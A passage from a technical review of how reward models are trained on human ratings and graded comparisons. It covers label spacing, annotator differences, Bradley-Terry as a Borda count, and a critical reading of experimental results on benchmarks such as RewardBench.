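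Separate labels are more useful for losses that can represent disagreement. When annotators disagree, Bradley-Terry training keeps the reward difference finite if it uses their separate votes, but not if it uses only the majority label. Ordered logit also requires separate labels to estimate how much annotators vary, because replacing ratings of 1, 4 and 5 with a single number discards that information. However, keeping labels separate makes the training set larger and gives more influence to careless annotators, whom a median or majority would often overrule.

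### Annotators with different ranges

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) treat a rating as an estimate of utility, meaning how good the annotator finds the text. An average of ratings then represents average utility only if the annotator perceives equal distances between labels, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider this impossible to verify.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also show that averages can be biased even when the steps between labels are equal, because labels are coarse. Suppose an annotator perceives quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole label. Every story by system X is worth 3.0 and gets a 3. Half of system Y's stories are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. X has the higher average quality, at 3.0 against 2.6, but Y has the higher average label, at 3.5 against 3. Unlike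 the reversals that Liddell and Kruschke found, this one can occur without random variation in the annotator's impressions. It can happen only when the systems' average qualities are less than one label apart, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out is common when a new system improves slightly on an old one.

Averaging scores across annotators is also difficult because people use different parts of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, one annotator may give scores between 0 and 10 while another gives scores between 90 and 100. If they rate different responses, the harsh annotator's favourite gets a lower training target than the lenient annotator's least favourite. If they rate the same responses, the constant gap between them cancels when the responses are compared, but differences in how widely they spread their scores do not. Someone who spreads scores over 60 points has six times the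 influence of someone who uses 10. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2003 theorem by Craig Boutilier showing that averaging is safe if all annotators agree on the best and worst outcomes and give them the same two scores. Reference examples of a correct and an incorrect answer might achieve this in translation, but good answers vary too much for this to work in stories or open-ended conversation.

A common remedy is to convert each annotator's ratings to z-scores by subtracting that person's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This adjusts for some annotators being harsher or more lenient than others. But the conversion is linear, so equal steps between ratings stay equal, even if an annotator perceives the step from 1 to 2 as larger than the step from 2 to 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that ratings need not be normally distributed, so matching means and standard deviations does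 not make two people's scores comparable. Z-scores can also remove real differences in response quality, because an annotator who happened to receive better responses will have their average pulled down to everyone else's.

To test averaging in practice, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowdworkers judge stories by a human writer and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They expected readers to prefer each model size to the next smaller one, to prefer the human to the smallest model, and to be indifferent between the human and the largest. Average ratings on a five-label scale matched two of these five expectations. All five were matched when readers instead saw five stories from each system and then gave the percentage chance that one system was the better writer.

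The result is consistent with the theoretical criticism, but other factors could also explain it. In two of the three failures, the average ratings differed in the expected direction, but not significantly. In the third, readers rated the largest model above the human, which is an error only if the expectation of no preference between them was correct. The alternative question also requires an overall judgment of a system, so it differs from a rating in more than the spacing of the scale points. The experiment was about evaluation, not training, and judgments about whole systems cannot provide the score for each response that a reward model needs.

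### Models of individual raters

Statisticians can also estimate each rater's standards along with the quality of the responses. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, to ratings of summaries. For neighbouring labels c and c + 1,

log[P(c + 1)/P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the aspect being rated, and τ_c a threshold. A rater who is one unit more severe has 2.7 times lower odds of giving the higher of the two labels. The thresholds can be unevenly spaced, but the spacing is the same for all raters.

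*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same model for leaderboards, because a lenient judge can otherwise lift a weaker system above a stronger one. It adds that treating ordinal scores as interval data can reverse estimated effects, and collecting more data does not fix this. AI annotators also differ in severity. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), scores for online comments from people and from language models had a rank correlation of 0.92. Yet across 34 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general capability index, so replacing one AI annotator with another may shift the labels even if the ranking hardly changes.

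Severity matters less in graded comparisons, because the same person judges both responses. But annotators may differ in how readily they say "much better". This calls for stretching each annotator's thresholds rather than shifting them, since a shift would represent a preference for the first or second position. An ordinal analysis can still assume equal steps if its outcome is calculated by subtracting ratings. The model in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) does this, even though it has unequal thresholds and a shift for each participant.

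For reward models, Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for individual raters after training. The method fits a slope α and an offset β for each person j:

rating = αⱼ × reward + βⱼ + noise

The method then pulls each rater's offset (generosity) and slope (spread of scores) towards the average for all raters, more strongly for people with few ratings. Raj tested it on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting a person's scores fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.58 percent. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46 percent, and correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74 percent. People in PRISM therefore seem to differ mostly in how generous they are, and less in how far they spread their scores.

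If the slope is positive, the correction does not change which response a person is predicted to prefer, and accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3 percent. It is still an interval method because it treats every person's scale as a linear function of the same reward. A formula that had forecast the gains on four datasets of continuous ratings predicted a gain of 17.96 percent on MultiPref, a dataset of ordinal preferences, but the actual gain was 0.47 percent. Raj attributes the gap to the ordinal data violating the model's assumption that effects are normally distributed.

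Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid a shared scale altogether. They sort comparisons into groups, for example one group per annotator, and rank the comparisons within each group by strength. The strength can come from an indirect signal, such as how quickly the annotator answered. Training makes the reward differences follow this ranking and keeps all of them above 0. Suppose an annotator answered one comparison faster than another, and the model's reward differences for them are 2 and 1. The model picks the stronger comparison first with probability

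exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.67

and then places the weaker one above 0 with probability 0.73, so the loss is −log(0.67 × 0.73) = 0.72. Nothing in this calculation requires one person's fast answer to match another's. The same approach could rank an annotator's "much better" labels above their own "slightly better" ones. In simulations in which groups differed in speed, the method needed 61 to 83 percent of the data that ordinary Bradley-Terry training needed for the same performance.

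None of these methods lets each annotator space the labels differently in a full ordinal model. Afsharrad and colleagues learn one set of thresholds for everyone, and the Rasch models only shift the thresholds. Personal thresholds would require enough labels from each person to locate every cut point, which is difficult when someone rarely uses the middle of the scale. They would also be hard to separate from noise. Khorasani and colleagues note a similar problem for prompts, where thresholds that can widen freely for each prompt can absorb any change in how noisy its labels are.

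### Bradley-Terry training as a vote count

Binary comparisons avoid the question of how far apart the labels are, but pooling them across annotators still amounts to using a particular voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training on comparisons pooled across annotators ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

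The reason lies in the loss. At its minimum, the average win probability that the model predicts for each response equals the average share of votes that the response actually received:

average over z of S(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda count of y

The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to appear, and a model that can assign any reward to each response.

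With only two responses, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but with three it may not be. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives red a score 0.31 higher than blue's, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Red scores higher because everyone prefers it to green, while two people rank blue last. Without green, blue would win by 3 votes to 2.

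The Borda count uses the number of options a person ranks between two responses as a rough proxy for how strongly they prefer one to the other. The result depends on which other responses are in the data, so adding near-copies of one response can change the rewards of others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this is a particular problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

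Squared-error training on ratings combines people's ratings differently, because it learns the average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises college applicants and could mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose three quarters of users rate an answer 3 if it mentions the grants and 4 if it doesn't, while the remaining quarter rate it 5 and 1. Users prefer the answer without the grants in three quarters of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry training gives that answer the higher reward. The mean ratings are 3.5 with the grants and 3.25 without, so squared-error training gives the higher reward to the answer that mentions them.

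That advantage depends on interval data. In this example, mentioning the grants comes out ahead only if the distance from 1 to 5 is more than three times the distance from 3 to 4 and both groups mean the same thing by the labels. Giving weight to intense preferences is also not always desirable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count tends to give such preferences less weight.

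The two methods often agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the methods give the same order when the variation between annotators has the same distribution for every response and is independent across responses. The steady and divisive responses described earlier would break this condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from binary comparisons alone. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a case in which the option with the highest total utility never comes first on any question and loses the Borda count.

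Later work narrows the conditions under which the Borda result applies. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward model restricted to a linear function of fixed features cannot reproduce the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a more serious failure, in which such a model can rank a response that every annotator prefers below the alternative, because its few parameters must also fit all the other comparisons.

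Combining the votes before training also changes the result. Halpern and colleagues show that replacing each pair's votes with the majority choice turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the colour example, blue then comes first because it beats both other options. A developer who takes majority votes to clean the data can therefore reverse the order of two rewards without changing the loss.

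Many datasets have only one label per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that training then follows the pairwise majority, which for such a pair is one person's choice. If one of the five people above were picked at random to compare red and blue, the label would favour red 40 percent of the time, even though most of the group prefers blue.

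Neither voting rule shows how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues note that a single comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, since half the votes go each way in both cases. Under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to distinguish them. Graded comparisons could also distinguish them, because the indifferent population would give mostly weak labels and the divided one mostly strong labels in both directions. Averaging the labels first would erase this difference, since both averages would be near zero.

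## Experiments that train reward models under different assumptions

Researchers have tested some of these choices by training reward models on different labels or with different losses. They mostly judge the results by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the better response gets the higher reward.

### Ratings against comparisons

In an early test in machine translation, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons for 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks. The translations formed 400 pairs, chosen to be similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students rated the translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Another group of 14 compared the two translations in each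 pair and could also state no preference.

Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was similar for the ratings (0.231) and the comparisons (0.239). Converting each student's ratings to z-scores raised alpha for the ratings to 0.282, which suggests that students favoured different parts of the scale. On repeated items, students agreed with their own earlier answers more in the comparisons (0.509) than in the ratings (0.401), but the difference was not significant. Keeping only the most consistent students raised alpha more for the ratings (to 0.506, with eight students) than for the comparisons (to 0.391, with five). The figures for the two tasks are not strictly comparable, because Kreutzer and colleagues calculated alpha on an interval scale for ratings and on an ordinal scale for comparisons.

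Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a small neural network on each kind of label, using squared error for the standardised ratings and the Bradley-Terry loss for the comparisons. They tested both networks on 1,314 other translations, measuring how much editing each translation needed to match a reference translation. Better translations need less editing, so a useful reward has a negative rank correlation with this measure. The correlation was −0.219 for the network trained on ratings and −0.131 for the one trained on comparisons. They concluded that ratings are more useful for estimating translation quality.

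This result is weaker evidence about human rating scales than it seems. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels calculated from an automatic quality score, the gap was even wider, at −0.257 against −0.131, so the way students used the five labels is unlikely to be the main cause. The test also favours ratings because it ranks translations of different sentences against one another. Bradley-Terry rewards have no common level across sentences, so a network could order every pair correctly and still do badly on this test. Ratings do provide a common level, but that advantage is separate from having equal steps.

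Developers who have only ratings can turn them into comparisons. For UltraFeedback and datasets derived from it, Lambert describes pairing the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. This uses only the order of the ratings, and equal ratings produce no comparison. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), 57.4 percent of pairs tied after such a conversion. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that comparisons derived from ratings produced relatively weak Bradley-Terry models. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time don't make the fine distinctions that a comparison requires.

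"HelpSteer2-Preference: Complementing Ratings with Preferences" adds separate comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses. It trains every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tests each on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench. The overall score is the average accuracy over four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning).

| Loss | Started from Llama 3.1 | Started from the squared-error model |
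|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | |
| Binary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margins | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on comparisons is 0.3 points behind the one trained on ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format and training approach matter little, as long as the loss uses preference strength well. The equivalence is plausible, since the gap is smaller than the standard error of about half a point for a score near 92 on a benchmark of this size. The 1.2-point gain from scaling is more likely to be real, but the table has only one score per loss and doesn't show how much scores vary between repeated training runs.

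The margins and the weights are the same numbers, 1, 2 and 3, but only the weights improved the overall score. The gain must therefore depend on how the numbers enter the loss as well as on their spacing. Wang and colleagues do not report trying other weights, such as 1, 2 and 6, so their result does not show that "much better" should get three times the weight of "slightly better".

Margins and binary training also had different strengths despite their equal overall scores. Margins raised accuracy on safety from 90.5 to 94.6 but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8 and on hard chat from 80.3 to 78.5. Hard chat requires telling a great response from a good one, and some of its correct answers are GPT-4's judgments. Wang and colleagues' best model came within 2.2 points of a leading rival on the parts with human answers, but was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the parts with GPT-4's answers.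 A difference of a few points in this category may therefore partly reflect how closely a reward model's preferences match GPT-4's.

Training on both ratings and comparisons worked best. Further training with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss raised the squared-error model's score from 93.0 to 93.7, whereas the margin loss left it unchanged and the binary loss lowered it slightly. Wang and colleagues then extended the weight change from scaled training by about 50 percent, which raised the score to 94.1. They attribute the improvement from combining the labels to complementary information in ratings and comparisons. This explanation fits HelpSteer2, where many pairs have equal ratings but a consistent preference.

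### Ordinal ratings as the model's output

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, put the ordinal scale in the reward model's output instead of in the human labels. Their model reads one response and gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, taken from the underlying language model's own probabilities for those digits. Most of the training data come from public datasets that record only which response won. Treating the two ratings as independent, the model's probability that the chosen response is better is

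P = Σ P(chosen response is rated s) × P(rejected response is rated below s)

with the sum running over the ratings s from 1 to 9. The loss is −log P. It depends only on the order of the ratings, so replacing the top rating of 9 with 90 would change nothing.

Chen and colleagues' model treats ratings as ordinal during training but as interval when it computes a reward. The reward is the average of the nine ratings, weighted by their probabilities, which assumes equal steps between ratings. Suppose the model gives response A a 60 percent chance of a 6 and a 40 percent chance of a 1, and response B a 100 percent chance of a 5. A has the higher rating with probability 0.6, but its average is only 4, so B gets the higher reward. If the bottom rating counted as 4 instead of 1, with the next three ratings spaced between 4 and 5, the ratings would keep their order, but A would average 5.2 and get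 the higher reward.

Chen and colleagues compared this loss with the binary Bradley-Terry loss in a 32-billion-parameter model. Bradley-Terry training lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on four benchmarks, including from 91.3 to 89.9 on RewardBench. They attribute the difference to treating the reward as an ordinal variable. But a standard Bradley-Terry model also produces a single number instead of a distribution, so the gain could come from representing uncertainty.

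They also tried using the most probable rating as the reward instead of the average. Accuracy fell by 8.7 to 17.5 points. They attribute the drop to frequent ties, since this method allows only nine possible rewards. The result supports averaging as a way to break ties, but not the assumption that ratings are equally spaced, because averaging unevenly spaced ratings would also break ties.

Chen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on role-playing conversations. The ordinal model had a pairwise accuracy of 71.3 percent, against 71.0 for Bradley-Terry with margins and 70.4 without. After they added general conversations to the training data, Bradley-Terry with margins was more accurate, at 75.3 percent against 74.4 for the ordinal model. The ordinal model was still slightly better at picking a good response out of five to ten, succeeding 54.1 percent of the time against 53.4.

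A further version adds absolute labels. Annotators mark responses as bad, normal or good, and training pushes the model's ratings of them towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Chen and colleagues thus chose the spacing of the quality levels in advance, by giving each level three ratings. Adding the labels raised pairwise accuracy on the role-playing test to 75.8 percent. It improved scores on a benchmark of verifiable answers by 1.1 to 2.1 points, but lowered them on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points at all four model sizes. Chen and colleagues suspect the drop came from errors in the general-purpose quality labels, which an AI model produced with simple manual corrections.

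### Fixed and learned spacing on the same labels

Afsharrad and colleagues made the most direct comparison of fixed and learned spacing by training reward models on the same graded comparisons with six losses. Three use numbers set in advance as margins, weights or soft labels. The other three use learned thresholds: ordered logit with mirrored thresholds, ordered logit with independent thresholds, and the all-threshold loss. The researchers trained models with each loss on HelpSteer2 (HS2) and HelpSteer3 (HS3), starting from Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models with seven or eight billion parameters. The first table gives average RewardBench accuracy, with the best score in each column in bold.

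| Loss | Llama, HS2 | Mistral, HS2 | Zephyr, HS2 | Llama, HS3 | Mistral, HS3 | Zephyr, HS3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 80.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 75.4 |
| Weights | 75.7 | **80.0** | 78.1 | 78.1 | **75.6** | 73.0 | 76.8 |
| Soft labels | 72.2 | 69.4 | **80.7** | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Ordered logit, mirrored | **84.3** | 77.9 | 76.8 | **80.7** | 74.9 | **76.4** | **78.5** |
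| Ordered logit, independent | 80.9 | 76.7 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 75.1 |
| All-threshold | 82.0 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 75.3 |

The second gives total accuracy on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models.

| Loss | Llama, HS2 | Mistral, HS2 | Zephyr, HS2 | Llama, HS3 | Mistral, HS3 | Zephyr, HS3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 65.7 | 60.7 | 62.5 | 65.0 | **62.0** | 60.9 | 62.8 |
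| Weights | 62.1 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 67.3 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 58.8 | 53.5 | 62.7 | 67.1 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 59.9 |
| Ordered logit, mirrored | 65.1 | **64.7** | **63.7** | **67.6** | 60.1 | **61.5** | **63.8** |
| Ordered logit, independent | 61.6 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 66.6 | 60.8 | 56.3 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold | **65.8** | 60.1 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 56.5 | 55.3 | 60.7 |

The scores support a narrower claim than Afsharrad and colleagues' statement that their ordinal methods consistently match or exceed the fixed ones. Mirrored ordered logit has the highest mean on both benchmarks, but it comes first in only three of six settings on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. With Zephyr on HelpSteer2, it scores 3.9 points below soft labels on RewardBench. The other two losses with learned thresholds have lower means than margins do on both benchmarks. Learning the spacing is therefore not enough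 to improve accuracy, and much of mirrored ordered logit's advantage may come from forcing the thresholds to be symmetric.

All of these scores come from a single random seed, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. A separate experiment gives a rough idea of how much. Afsharrad and colleagues retrained the mirrored Llama model on HelpSteer2 after moving 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the labels by one level. The RewardBench averages were 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6, against 84.3 for the original labels. Accuracy did not fall steadily as more labels moved, so chance probably explains much of the 3.8-point range. The mean lead of mirrored ordered logit over weights is smaller than that range, at under 2 points.

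Tuning may also have helped the learned thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues adjusted the penalty λ for each model and dataset, but describe no similar search for margins, weights or soft labels. They also excluded checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from periods when the thresholds were changing rapidly. The tables omit binary Bradley-Terry, so readers cannot tell from them how much any of the six losses gains from using preference strength.

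### Moving the labels by one level

In their label-shift experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved each label up or down at random with equal probability, except that labels at the ends could not leave the scale. This creates random errors, with no consistent bias for the learned thresholds to absorb. They nevertheless present the experiment as a test of systematic errors, such as an annotator who always overstates preferences, and say that the thresholds absorb them.

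The shift also cannot reverse a preference. A label of +1 becomes 0 or +2, and −1 becomes 0 or −2. Only ties gain a direction, and they gain each direction equally often. Since pairwise accuracy depends on direction, almost any sensible loss might stay accurate under this test. Afsharrad and colleagues ran it only on mirrored ordered logit, so it does not show that learned thresholds are more robust than fixed numbers.

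Consistent errors would be more informative. If annotators exaggerated every preference, turning +1 into +2 and −1 into −2, mirrored thresholds could correct for much of the error by moving symmetrically. Only independent thresholds could adjust if annotators shifted every label towards the first response.

Replacing labels with completely random ones did more damage. The RewardBench average fell to 80.4 with 25 percent of the labels replaced, 75.7 with 50 percent, 72.2 with 75 percent and 53.2 with all of them. With half of the labels random, mirrored ordered logit still matched the weighted loss trained on clean labels in the same setting, and beat soft labels. Learned thresholds alone seem unlikely to compensate for losing half of the data, so the fixed methods may have been poorly tuned in that setting or scored low by chance.

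### Predicting the strength of a preference

A reward model can rank responses well without learning how strong the preferences are. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore tested whether the Llama models could predict the human label for 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. Ordered logit predicts the label directly through its thresholds. For the losses with fixed numbers, the researchers froze the trained models and fitted thresholds to the models' reward differences.

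| Loss | Exact label | Within one level | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Margins | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Ordered logit, mirrored | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

Ordered logit is clearly ahead, though it predicted 60.2 percent of labels exactly on the training pairs, about twice its rate on new pairs. Unlike the exact-label figures, the mean absolute error treats the levels as equally spaced, because it counts the levels between the predicted and actual labels.

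The other losses perform suspiciously poorly. Guessing at random among seven labels would be right 14.3 percent of the time, and always predicting a tie would probably do better. Wang and colleagues had 352 held-out pairs after dropping ties, so if the 448 pairs are the same set with ties included, 96 of them (21 percent) are ties. All three fixed methods score below 21 percent, and ordered logit scores only about 8 points above it.

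The procedure for fitting the thresholds may be the cause, because it could move the thresholds but could not rescale the rewards, and the ordered-logit formula assumes noise of a fixed size. If a model's reward differences are typically around 10, far larger than the assumed noise, each badly misranked pair adds a very large loss, and the fit may place the thresholds poorly for all the other pairs. Dividing the rewards by a fitted constant would address this without retraining the model. The experiment shows that ordered logit learns something useful about preference strength, but it does not show that the other models' rewards lack that information.

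### Finer labels and tied pairs

Liu and colleagues studied how many levels a label should have. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to estimate the probability that each response in a pair would be preferred, then converted that probability into labels with two, three or five levels. A fourth version used the probability itself as the label. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on each version, with five runs each. The table shows mean accuracy on RewardBench.

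| Label | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels (0, 1) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (0, 0.5, 1) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1) | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a middle label produced most of the improvement, raising accuracy by about 3.5 points in both models. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, every version scored between 93 and slightly above 94 percent, and the differences were about the size of the variation between runs.

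Liu and colleagues generated the finer labels to satisfy their own unbiasedness condition, so the labels have the correct spacing by construction. The experiment therefore shows how finer labels can help when their spacing is correct. To test the effect of incorrect spacing, they could have generated the slight preferences at 0.2 and 0.8 but trained on, for example, 0.35 and 0.65.

The size of the gain also depends on how noisy the two-level labels are. The large reward model's probabilities were too extreme to resemble human disagreement, so the researchers divided its reward differences by 20/3 before calculating them. When two rewards differ by 4, this raises the chance that a two-level label favours the worse response from 2 to 35 percent. Finer labels help more when two-level labels are this noisy. The gain also depends on the loss. With a hinge loss, which stops pushing two rewards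 apart once they differ by a set amount, five levels beat two by only 0.8 points in the Llama model.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues held the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share labelled as ties. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and on held-out pairs from the training dataset. They also compared the model's predicted probabilities with those of the large reward model, using cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the probabilities are closer.

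| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Llama, held-out | Llama, loss | Gemma, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 92.2% | 1.04 | 83.2% | 93.6% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 93.4% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 93.4% | 0.42 | 82.8% | 95.3% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 92.7% | 0.53 | 82.4% | 95.2% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 34.3% | 0.69 | 49.3% | 48.1% | 0.69 |

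Liu and colleagues conclude that a certain proportion of ties improves training. The gains are 1 to 2 points on held-out pairs, but the RewardBench results show no consistent pattern. More surprisingly, accuracy falls little when ties replace decisive labels. With 75 percent ties, only 8,192 pairs have a label marking one response as better, yet both models score within about a point of their results without ties on RewardBench. Training only on ties fails, as expected, because a model can then fit the labels perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

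Ties had a much larger effect on the loss than on accuracy. With 25 percent ties, Gemma's loss fell from 6.48 to 0.60, while its RewardBench accuracy rose by less than 2 points. Ties limit how large the rewards grow. Without that limit, the model becomes extremely confident even when it is wrong. The fall in loss is good evidence that the rewards are closer to the right overall size, but weaker evidence about their relative spacing, since dividing all the rewards by a constant could also have lowered the loss.

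### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Liu and colleagues' results illustrate a general limit of pairwise accuracy, which is that it ignores the size of reward differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as how often the reward difference has the same sign as the true difference, and notes that researchers mainly evaluate reward models this way. If a model gives three responses rewards of 1, 2 and 3, changing the 3 to 30 leaves its accuracy the same. Because the responses in each pair answer the same prompt, applying a different order-preserving change to each prompt's rewards would not affect accuracy either.

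The spacing of the training labels can still influence accuracy. When labels conflict, recoding them can reverse the order of two rewards, as it did in the example with three annotators. A reward model also fits many prompts with one set of parameters, so a label on one pair can affect the ranking of other pairs. If a developer needs only a good ranking, higher accuracy is a sound reason to choose one loss over another. But higher accuracy does not show that the distances between rewards match the differences people perceive.

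The comparisons above change the whole loss, the number of levels or the kind of label, so they cannot isolate the effect of the spacing between ratings. A more direct test would be to train reward models with the same loss, coding "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3 in some runs and as 1, 2 and 6 in others. If accuracy barely differed between the two codings over several random seeds, developers who need only rankings could worry less about the spacing.

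Squared error would instead capture distances, but it can miss errors in ranking. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that a small error of one kind does not generally imply a small error of the other. Suppose 99 of 100 responses have true rewards between 0 and 0.01, and the last has a reward of 1. A model that shuffles the rewards of the first 99 but gets the last one right has a squared error of at most 0.0001, yet orders about half of all pairs wrongly. Conversely, if three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a model that predicts 0, 1 and 200 ranks them perfectly but has a very large squared error.

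Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation, which isolates the distances between rewards by correlating the absolute difference in predicted reward for each pair of responses with the absolute difference in true reward. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A model that gives them 0, 2 and 3 ranks every pair correctly but has a distance correlation of only 0.5, because it makes the first gap larger than the second. A model that gives them 0, −1 and −3 has a distance correlation of 1 even though it ranks every pair wrongly. The measure therefore supplements accuracy. Multiplying all the predicted rewards by a positive constant does not change the correlation, so it reflects their relative spacing and not their overall scale.

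Calculating it exactly requires the true rewards, which exist in simulations but not for human preferences. Replacing the true rewards with the labels' codes would again assume equal steps between labels. A developer could instead check whether "much better" pairs tend to have larger reward differences than "better" pairs, and whether "better" pairs tend to have larger differences than "slightly better" pairs. This would test whether the model has learned the order of the preference strengths without assigning distances between them.

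The overall scale of the rewards also affects a result from Afsharrad and colleagues, who compared binary Bradley-Terry with mirrored ordered logit on RewardBench, using Llama models trained on HelpSteer2. Ordered logit ranked 282 pairs wrongly, and Bradley-Terry ranked 433 wrongly. In these errors, the rejected response's reward exceeded the chosen one's by an average of 0.50 for ordered logit and 3.83 for Bradley-Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as an 87 percent reduction in the severity of errors and a sign of better calibration.

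The 87 percent fall in average error depends on the scale of the rewards, but the 35 percent fall in the number of errors does not. Dividing every Bradley-Terry reward by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 without correcting any rankings. The penalty on the thresholds similarly limits the scale of the rewards. In a run on HelpSteer3, Afsharrad and colleagues found that it kept average rewards on evaluation data at roughly 0 to 2 for chosen responses and −1 to −2 for rejected ones. Binary Bradley-Terry has no such penalty, so its rewards can spread much further apart.

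The largest errors are up to 20 for Bradley-Terry and about 2.5 for ordered logit, but these are in different units for the same reason. A fairer comparison would divide each model's average error by its average reward difference on the pairs it ranks correctly. Afsharrad and colleagues analysed only the wrongly ranked pairs, so a reader can't tell from their figures whether ordered logit's errors are small relative to its rewards.

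## When the spacing of rewards changes the fine-tuned model

Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different language models, depending on how the fine-tuning method uses the reward.

### What the data leave open and what the method ignores

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test of whether a kind of data is sufficient for a given purpose. Even unlimited data may fit several reward functions equally well, but the data are sufficient if all of those functions lead to the same result when used for that purpose.

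Comparisons from annotators who never make mistakes reveal only the order of the responses. If annotators make mistakes in the pattern the Bradley-Terry model assumes, unlimited comparisons also reveal how far apart the responses' rewards are, so noisy comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Choices between gambles reveal relative distances even when those choices contain no noise. Suppose the worst of three responses has a reward of 1 and the best has a reward of 5. An annotator who finds the middle response as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best and the worst values the middle response at 3. An annotator who would accept the gamble only if the chance of the best response were at least 75 percent values the middle response at 4. This gives the spacing of rewards a concrete meaning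 that suits fine-tuning, because a language model also produces good and bad responses with certain probabilities.

### Three responses under three methods

Suppose a starting model gives these three responses equal probability. The rewards are 1, 3 and 5 in one case and 1, 4 and 5 in the other, so only the spacing differs.

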